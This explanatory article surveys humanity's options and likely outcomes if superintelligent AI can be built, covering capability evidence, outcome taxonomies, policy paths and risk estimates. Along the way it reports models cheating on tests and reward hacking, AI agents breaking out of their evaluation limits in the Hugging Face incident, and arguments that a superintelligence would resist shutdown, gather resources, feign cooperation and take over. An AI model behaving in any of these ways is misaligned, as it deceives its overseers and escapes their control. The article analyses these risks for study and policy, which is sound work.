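# Strategic options for humanity if superintelligent AI can be built, and who is able to act on them

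## What is superintelligence, and when is an option open to an actor?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and research. As of late 2026, nobody has built it, but several companies are trying. Some of their leaders expect to succeed within a few years, while many forecasters expect it to take decades. If superintelligence can be built, governments and companies could stop short of it, approach it slowly, race one another to it or share control of it. They could also build it and find that nobody controls it. How much say a person or institution has depends on what they are able to do, which differs enormously between, for example, a president and a student.

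### The basic terms

A system that could run a drug company's research and a military's war planning better than the people who now do those jobs would be a superintelligence. A program that beats every human at chess is not one, because it can do nothing else. Common Dreams, reporting a warning by Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang, includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence. Vast capability and self-improvement are often discussed together, but a system could be vastly capable without ever having worked on its own design.

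*Alignment* means that an AI pursues what its makers or users intend. The word also refers to research towards that goal. If a programmer asks an AI to make a piece of software pass its tests, a misaligned AI might delete the tests instead of fixing the fault. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He said that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* holds that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this requires more technical work.

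*Loss of control* is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. In Christiano's scenario, a president could no more stop such systems than a private citizen could stop the US military.

*Compute* means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's processors, and the processing done on them. *Model weights* are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how a model behaves. They are stored in files, so a thief who copied the files would have the model without paying to train it, but would still need compute to run it.

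An *intelligence explosion* is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Companies usually call this recursive self-improvement. A model that speeds up research brings the next model sooner, and that model does more of the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster. AI adds little to the total at first, but once its contribution rivals that of humans, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate. The paper forecasts that a century's worth of technological progress would follow in under ten years, though unevenly. Mathematics could advance quickly, while drug development would still have to wait for slow experiments.

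### Who can act, and three tests

Six kinds of actor matter here. The first two are the governments of the United States and China, which command armies, laws and very large budgets. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their employees do this work and can refuse to. Other states have territory, markets and votes in international bodies, while private individuals have mostly their voices, votes and labour. A separate question is whether any of these actors could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined.

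An option is *actionable* for one of these actors if the actor has the means to carry it out (money, legal authority, chips or force), it would take effect in time, and it would noticeably change the odds of an outcome.

Actors have less time to use an option than it seems, because an intelligence explosion would speed up events without speeding up people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a twentieth century that runs ten times as fast, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Some measures, such as an agreement to share power, may also be possible only before the explosion, while nobody yet knows who will come out ahead.

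People tend to confuse the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that they can do something about it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast of an event about whether a given course of action would change that figure. "Noticeably" is a vague standard for such a change. If humanity's survival is at stake, shifting the odds by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a great deal, but nobody can estimate them nearly that precisely.

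A US president who wanted to "pause AI" could set agencies to work within days and ask Congress for a law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, Common Dreams reports, would prohibit superintelligent systems and suspend advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. Because most of the leading developers are American, a US pause would change the odds, though by less than a pause that China joined. The option is therefore open to the president, even though Donald Trump opposes a slowdown. The tests deliberately leave out willingness, so an option stays open to an actor who refuses it, and other people can try to change that actor's mind.

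A chief executive can halt his own company's training runs within a day, but not anyone else's, so the effect on the odds depends on whether rivals follow. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Trump as opponents. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar appeal days earlier. Calling for a slowdown does not by itself slow development, and outside reviewers who were inside Anthropic from August to October found it improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. A few weeks is too short a time to judge the appeal's effect, however.

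A student can make the same call for a halt, but nothing stops, because she has no training run to halt and no agency to instruct. She can join a march, and a politician may take notice if enough people join. But the option to assess is then organising a movement, which needs people, money and years of work, and which may be assessed more favourably than her call alone.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

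The most cited measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the test suite. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks of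 about one human work week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A computer can check success on most of these tasks, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks. Results are much weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from its office to six models, including the two that lead its capability index. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

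The developers' own figures on AI doing AI research show the same unevenness. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision) completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and at 25% of those writing code to serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, relays the caveat that the mix of tasks may have shifted as staff learned what to hand over. It adds that, according to the researchers, the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people. The Indian Express reports that people at Anthropic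 also remain in charge and use the models mostly as research assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such company data to question benchmark extrapolations. He calculates that AI can complete real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Benchmark extrapolations at the same success rate give task lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

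Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI makes two years of AI research progress happen in one. As Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's August 2026 risk report held that its models had not reached that point. METR then studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On Anthropic's own capability index the factor was 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),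 agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is the best outside evidence so far, but it is weaker than the headlines it produced. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of it on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI's record does not show a doubling either. By its internal version of Epoch's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster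 than the 14 a year that Epoch finds for the field since late 2024. A fair reading is that one company has probably seen a large acceleration on checkable tasks for about a year, with people still directing the work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

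### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, and later paused some of its training. According to the account that introduces Christiano's lectures, the agents eventually took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. METR published an independent investigation of their behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August. The incident shows that present-day agents can break through the limits their maker sets, and that the maker can take a week to realise it. It was not a loss of control in the sense defined above, since people could still stop the agents, and it gives no evidence of a plan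 against humanity. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but without two escalations: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over fully. One incident cannot establish how far today's systems are from either escalation.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Applying the test of time requires a rough estimate of how much time there is, and forecasters disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is among those who expect the fastest progress. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI can do coding tasks that take people months by about now, and by the end of 2027 it can do tasks that take them more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts, and its April 2026 update puts the doubling time for task length at 4 to 4.5 months. Going from tasks of one work week to tasks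 of one work year means an increase by a factor of about 50, or between five and six doublings. At METR's latest rate, that takes about twenty months, which leads to the middle of 2028.

AI researchers as a group have expected much slower progress. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. Prediction markets and models that project from compute trends fall in between, with central estimates in the 2030s for AI that roughly matches people across most work.

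Different definitions explain some of the gap. The same researchers gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability. Changing only the wording of a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey also dates from 2023, so respondents had not seen the AI systems of 2026.

But the new data have not resolved the disagreement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that the world is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Naam finds that the same scenario overstates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. He also estimates that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. Mowshowitz relies mainly on benchmark scores at Anthropic,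 while Naam uses records of daily work at OpenAI and Google.

A treaty that takes six years to negotiate is an option if the surveyed researchers are right, but not if the AI Futures Project is. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for several futures and decide in advance what would make them stop planning for the slower ones. Their suggested triggers include AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In November 2026, the best models had reached about one work week on METR's tasks, and Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mostly as an assistant.

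## How could things turn out once superintelligence can be built?

People have proposed dozens of futures. *60+ Possible Futures*, a list that its author extended with readers' suggestions, includes a successful treaty, a religious AI that proclaims itself a messiah, and aliens who melt every computer on Earth. Four questions sort most of them:

1. Does anyone build superintelligence? If not, the reason may be an agreement, a war or collapse, or a technical barrier.
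2. Do humans control it? If not, humanity either dies out or survives without power.
3. How many hold that control? It may be one person or state, several powers that balance one another, or nearly everyone.
4. What do they do with it? They may keep it, share it, or hand rule to the AI itself.

The order of the questions matters because some answers make later questions pointless. For example, if nobody controls the system, it hardly matters which company built it. The end points are meant to last for generations, so a five-year pause or a short war is a stage on the way to one.

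### If nobody builds it

The simplest way to avoid superintelligence by agreement is a treaty that caps the computation used to train any model far below the level governments consider dangerous. *60+ Possible Futures* lists this next to harsher variants, such as a world government that records every keystroke and research meeting. Any such ban has to hold for as long as people have the knowledge and machines to break it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post on how advanced AI may upset the balance of power between nations, predicts that a moratorium would delay superintelligence by a few decades at most.

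War could have the same effect. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a state that is losing the race, sees that it will lose everything if it waits, and attacks the leader's AI programme. If the war destroys enough data centres, chip factories and skilled people, nobody will build superintelligence for a long time. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a forum post that sorts the far future into twelve classes, counts a disaster as an end point if civilisation has not regained its present technology a century later. A commenter objected that a disaster is an event, and that humanity could still reach another end point afterwards. The author agreed that it was an outlier. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* assumes that the survivors of a nuclear war would eventually face the same choice again, though they might choose differently if they remembered AI as the cause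 of the war.

A technical barrier would contradict the premise that superintelligence is possible, but nobody would know about the barrier in advance. Building superintelligence might take more energy than anyone has, or more ingenuity than human engineers have. Progress might also stall only somewhat above human level. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that even if progress stops before AI can take over AI research, weaker systems could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power through automation and manipulate whole populations.

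### If nobody controls it

Extinction is a much stronger claim than mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out what someone arguing for extinction must show: that AI creates a hazard, that the hazard does serious damage in the real world, and that the damage spreads on a large scale. They must then explain why nobody stops the damage, adapts to it or survives it somewhere. People live in scattered places under very different conditions, so a disease that killed billions might still leave some alive. Extinction is more plausible if a superintelligence remains active after the initial damage and has a reason to deal with the survivors.

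Superintelligent AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone. *60+ Possible Futures* describes a scenario in which many AI systems compete with one another and mostly ignore humanity, until too few resources remain for people to live on. Extinction could also happen with humans in control, if a malicious person used an obedient AI to kill everyone.

Definitions of this outcome also differ. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* uses "everyone dies" to mean that the population falls by more than 99.9% in the century after an AI takeover. At today's population, that could leave about eight million people alive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the killing of most or all humans, intentional or not, but excludes extinction through falling birth rates.

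People might also survive but lose the power to decide anything that matters to their future. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve futures in physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, called Zookeeper, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they lament their fate. An AI that has taken over might instead cure diseases and leave people better off than they are today, or it might keep them in conditions so bad that they would rather be dead. In most accounts, humanity loses power in a sudden takeover by a system that had pretended to cooperate.

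### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose its power slowly, without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but more because none of these systems can run without people. Firms need workers, and wages turn workers into customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator must keep enough of them cooperative. Ideologies need followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear.

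If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. A firm that keeps humans making its decisions loses business to firms that let AI make them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. These changes also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, and so get laws that let them automate more.

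The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through shares, welfare or a basic income while their role in economic decisions shrinks towards zero. GDP rises, but a growing share of it goes to computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though entertainment may be abundant. In an illustrative model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so if the model is right, rising pay would not show that the danger had passed.

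Oil states are a rough example of governments that do not need their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. So the comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that institutions can survive such a windfall, although Norway still needs its people to work.

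*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output moves away from what people working alone would have valued, important work will move away from those values too. This is a conjecture about where present habits could lead, and the study treats the permanent loss of power as a different and more pervasive condition.

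Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts scenarios in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He objects that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. He also points out that people act on what they expect. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their livelihoods could organise or revolt well before it does.

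Kulveit and colleagues can reply that those who resist lose out to those who do not, and that the state that should protect them is under the same pressure. This is convincing for a single firm or a small country, but less so for a large bloc that can set the rules of its own market. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a small sign of resistance, though it targets superintelligence rather than the replacement of workers. But open conflict over AI could also speed up the transfer of power, for instance if a government used AI to put down protests. Jedlička's objection therefore weakens the claim that present trends lead to disempowerment by default, but does not rule disempowerment out.

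Gradual disempowerment is also hard to place in the tree, because every AI system could obey its owner while humanity as a whole loses its influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems is not enough, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### If people keep control

Rule by one state, group or person is a *unipolar* outcome. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes one scenario in which a nuclear power builds superintelligence in secret, gains a decisive strategic advantage and can then demand whatever it likes from other countries. Life under unipolar rule would depend on the ruler. A state with working courts and elections might restrain itself, but an individual who commanded the system might not need the support of voters or soldiers.

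In a *multipolar* outcome, several powers persist and none can overpower the rest. The nuclear powers might build superintelligence together in one complex of data centres, under inspection, and align it to their governments' wishes. Or they might hold one another back through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, until they reach a treaty. For most people, life would be more like the present than in any other outcome with superintelligence. How they lived would depend on which country they were in, and countries without nuclear weapons might have little influence on the terms.

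Control could also be spread widely. Everyone might have a superintelligent assistant, with the assistants bound by law and keeping one another in check. Alternatively, a single system might draft policies, predict their effects and carry out only those that a majority of humanity votes for. Personal assistants would help malicious people as much as anyone else, and a single system would be a tempting target for anyone able to seize it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* points out more generally that preventing the killing of all humans requires someone with the power to do so. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals for what to aim at, finds a similar difficulty in plans that let people leave any community they dislike. The right to leave offers little protection unless some authority can overrule the strongest party, and people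 would have no way to leave that authority's jurisdiction.

How people use control can matter more than how many of them hold it. A state with a decisive advantage might give it up and grant all humans a roughly equal say, as in another story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*. A democratic world might still keep its factory farms. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* reserves first place for worlds that value animals, and possibly AI systems, and puts worlds that benefit only humans fourth. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats a near-ideal future as fragile, meaning that humanity could avoid every obvious disaster and still fall far short of it.

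The proposals in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* include abundance so great that there is more to gain from trade than from conquest, and a long period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what it values. Most of them don't explain how to reach the future they describe, in particular how to get through the years when AI is advancing quickly and who will hold power is still unsettled.

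People who control superintelligence might also choose to let it rule, perhaps because they think it would govern better or could work out what they want more accurately than they could say it. They might also strike a bargain in which AI successors take most of the universe and guarantee humanity a share, though it is hard to see what would enforce the guarantee afterwards. Two of Tegmark's scenarios involve such a handover. In Benevolent Dictator, everyone knows that an AI runs society and most people approve. In Descendants, AI systems replace humans, who regard them much as parents regard gifted children.

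A century later, a willing handover of power to AI may look the same as survival without power. The two differ in whether people understood what they were giving up and could have refused. That can be hard to establish, because someone who delegates one decision after another to an AI for convenience does so willingly each time.

### How published breakdowns differ

Published breakdowns cover the same outcomes but group them differently. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* sorts them by who ends up with power into three end points: unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. It groups extinction with disempowerment because humans lose in both cases.

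*Levels of Doom* sorts outcomes into eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. It argues that the word "doom" confuses discussion because some people use it only for extinction and others include disempowerment. For someone who puts extinction at 20% and permanent disempowerment at 40%, the "chance of doom" is either 20% or 60%, depending on the definition. The post also sets a high standard for eutopia, in which people must be free to grow into far more capable beings, with no ceiling on how much they can matter. A comfortable life under a kind AI therefore counts as disempowerment, although many people would call it a good outcome.

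*Ranking the endgames of AI development* comes closest to the four questions. It sorts outcomes using clearly defined yes-or-no branches, then ranks them by its author's preferences. "No ASI" (no artificial superintelligence) comes third, above worlds in which AI obeys only the company or government that made it. Someone who shared that ranking and expected the makers of ASI to keep control for themselves would prefer that nobody built it.

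Tegmark's list, the earliest of these, groups its twelve scenarios by how people and AI live together. Three avoid superintelligence altogether, through a surveillance state, a return to pre-technological life or self-destruction. Others fit the tree badly. In Libertarian Utopia, for example, humans, cyborgs and superintelligences coexist under property rights, and it is unclear who controls whom. Tegmark did not write the list as a forecast. He says in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* that when he asks friends about the future, they usually list what they want to avoid, and that people who never consider what they want are less likely to get it.

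*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) classifies beliefs rather than outcomes. Believers in dominance expect the first state or company with superintelligence to overpower all others. Believers in extinction expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and die out or be permanently disempowered. Believers in replacement expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Believers in dominance and extinction have similar expectations about the speed of progress but disagree about whether anyone can control superintelligence.

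| Breakdown | What it sorts by | Classes | Place for "never built" | Extinction and disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Who holds power | 3 | Mentioned, but without a number | Together |
| *Levels of Doom* | What becomes of humanity | 3 | None | Separate |
| *Ranking the endgames of AI development* | Yes-or-no questions, then preference | 12 | "No ASI" | Separate |
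| Tegmark's list, in Conn | How people and AI live together | 12 | Three scenarios | Separate |
| Amadori and colleagues | What experts believe | 3 | None of its own | Together |

### One forecast, worked through

Of these breakdowns, only *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives probabilities. Its author guesses that the leading project has a 2/3 chance of trying for a unipolar outcome and a 1/3 chance of trying for a multipolar one. He guesses that humanity avoids catastrophe in 1/4 of the unipolar attempts and 3/4 of the multipolar ones. He thinks unipolar attempts go worse because a racing project cuts corners on safety and because of the potential for misuse.

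Multiplying gives a 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%, chance of a successful unipolar outcome and a 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%, chance of a successful multipolar one. The remaining 7/12, about 58%, is the probability of catastrophe. Failed unipolar attempts contribute 50 percentage points of that (2/3 × 3/4), and failed multipolar attempts contribute about 8 (1/3 × 1/4).

Swapping the two attempt rates, so that the leader tries for a multipolar outcome two times in three, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5/12, or about 42%. Every ten percentage points that move from unipolar to multipolar attempts lower that chance by five points. The table also shows two other changes to the inputs.

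| Assumptions | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe | Never built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 17% | 25% | 58% | 0% |
| Attempt rates swapped | 8% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Survival of unipolar attempts raised to 1/2 | 33% | 25% | 42% | 0% |
| Original guesses, plus a 20% chance that nobody builds it | 13% | 20% | 47% | 20% |

Swapping the attempt rates gives the same 42% as making unipolar attempts twice as safe. Advocates of cooperation between states and advocates of safer national projects can therefore both cite this model in support. Choosing between the two approaches would require knowing which change is easier to bring about, which the model does not cover.

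The calculation also has no branch for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Its author left this out as very unlikely, so anyone who thinks a lasting ban is plausible has to add it. The 20% in the table is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that an attempt either reaches its goal or ends in catastrophe. But in one of the post's stories, rivals discover a secret bid for dominance and force the leader into a joint project, so a unipolar attempt produces a multipolar world. The swap also assumes that survival rates stay the same, although a government that joined a shared project reluctantly might be more likely to cheat. The 58% is not a measurement, because the four inputs are one person's guesses with no data behind them. The calculation is still useful for seeing which assumptions drive the result.

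### Policy paths

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risk of extinction from AI, sorts the coming years by what governments do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four paths:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI development worldwide (the off switch), and eventually use them for an internationally enforced stop to frontier development (the halt).
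- US National Project: the US government races to build superintelligence and to gain control over AI development everywhere.
- Light-Touch: governments leave most decisions to the companies, much as they do now.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects, and sometimes by doing it.

They judge each path by its risk of four catastrophes: loss of control, misuse (for example, terrorists using AI to make biological weapons), war between great powers, and the lock-in of harmful values or conditions, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. They consider only the halt acceptable.

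A single path can have several outcomes. A US national project, for example, could end in American rule over the world, in extinction, or in a war that destroys the project. Some outcomes can also be reached in more than one way, as a balance between several powers could grow out of mutual threats or a treaty. Paths can turn into one another, and Barnett and Scher expect the real course of events to be a mix of them. Their diagram of how one path leads to the next assumes that humanity avoids catastrophe at every step, so it is not a forecast.

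The difference is clearest for the halt, which could delay superintelligence without leading to the end point at which nobody builds it. MIRI's *Summary* describes a moratorium that would give researchers time to understand AI systems well enough to solve the safety problems, and would probably still allow narrow AI for work in biology and medicine. Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks. If development resumed after thirty years, people would still have to keep control of the system and agree on who would share in it.

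## Which outcomes deserve discussion if doom is the likely result?

Most discussion of superintelligence is about who will build it and what they will do with it. Those questions would hardly matter if nobody could control it, because the result would be the same whether an American company, the Chinese state or a United Nations laboratory built it. A *doomer* (a common label, and not necessarily an insult) is someone who thinks that superintelligence built by present methods would probably destroy or disempower humanity. For a doomer, the most important question is whether anyone builds superintelligence at all. Whether other people should agree depends largely on how likely they think a loss of control is.

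### The doomer argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* gives the reasoning more briefly.

The argument begins with the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power can require little more than connecting more chips. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took three days to go from untrained to better than any human.

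MIRI then argues that any system able to complete long and difficult projects will pursue its goals persistently. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win, and it needs no feelings to do this. A far more capable system with a goal in the real world would have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would make success less likely. It would also have reason to gather money, computers and influence, because they help with almost any goal.

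Developers also can't choose the goal reliably. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, without learning what the network is pursuing. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served its purpose until people invented junk food. Developers normally correct such mismatches by trial and error, but one serious error with a superintelligence could leave them no chance to try again. Testing it beforehand may not help much either. If you gave someone power in a board game and they knew you were watching, you would learn little about whether they would abuse great power in real life.

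MIRI holds that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, because most states of the world it might try to bring about are incompatible with human life. So not knowing its goal is no reason to think good and bad outcomes are equally likely.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. MIRI thinks humanity can still avoid extinction, and says on its home page that survival depends on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary.

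The argument gives good reason to think that superintelligence built by present methods would be dangerous, but it is less convincing as support for a figure as high as 90%. One critic, in a LessWrong comment on *The Problem*, objects that the essay relies on AI advancing very quickly once it nears human level. If developers had several years to work with systems near that level, they could study failures that killed nobody and correct their methods. The critic would have objected less to the weaker conclusion that the risk is very large and survival uncertain. MIRI answers that many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them at the first attempt. Nobody knows how much of what people learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones, and someone who expects much of it to apply can reasonably put the figure far below 90%.

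### Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano is less certain of disaster than MIRI but thinks it could come very soon. In his November 2026 lectures, he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes precautions will make the risk much lower, but considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. These odds are for a takeover, not extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards.

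His case depends in large part on how fast AI is progressing. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he believes AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He thinks something similar could happen in machine learning, which is messier and needs more compute but attracts far more investment. In four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

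In an interview for BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he also predicted that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on some AI systems to check others. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly, but he now expects the method to stop working at some point. The Alignment Research Center, which he runs, is working on an alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

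Stopping halfway could be difficult as well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that if a company held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, there is a good chance it would leak or be stolen. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of losing control in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them much. These figures fit together reasonably well, since a third multiplied by a half is about 17%.

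Christiano himself says that any such number is a subjective opinion, with no quantitative model or set of comparable past events behind it. His view of the pace rests partly on METR's study of Anthropic, which has a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with him, lists several ways the scenario could end better. For example, an AI that had seized control of its own scoring might pursue nothing further, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it. Nobody knows how probable these outcomes are, so a well-informed person could defend 20% or 70% on the same evidence.

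### Lower estimates

People often call such an estimate "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who co-founded the lecture series, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). MIRI quotes him giving 10% within twenty years and, in April 2024, more than 50%.

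EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* collects estimates of the risk made before the AI systems of 2026 existed. The median estimate in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting tournaments, put the risk at 0.38%.

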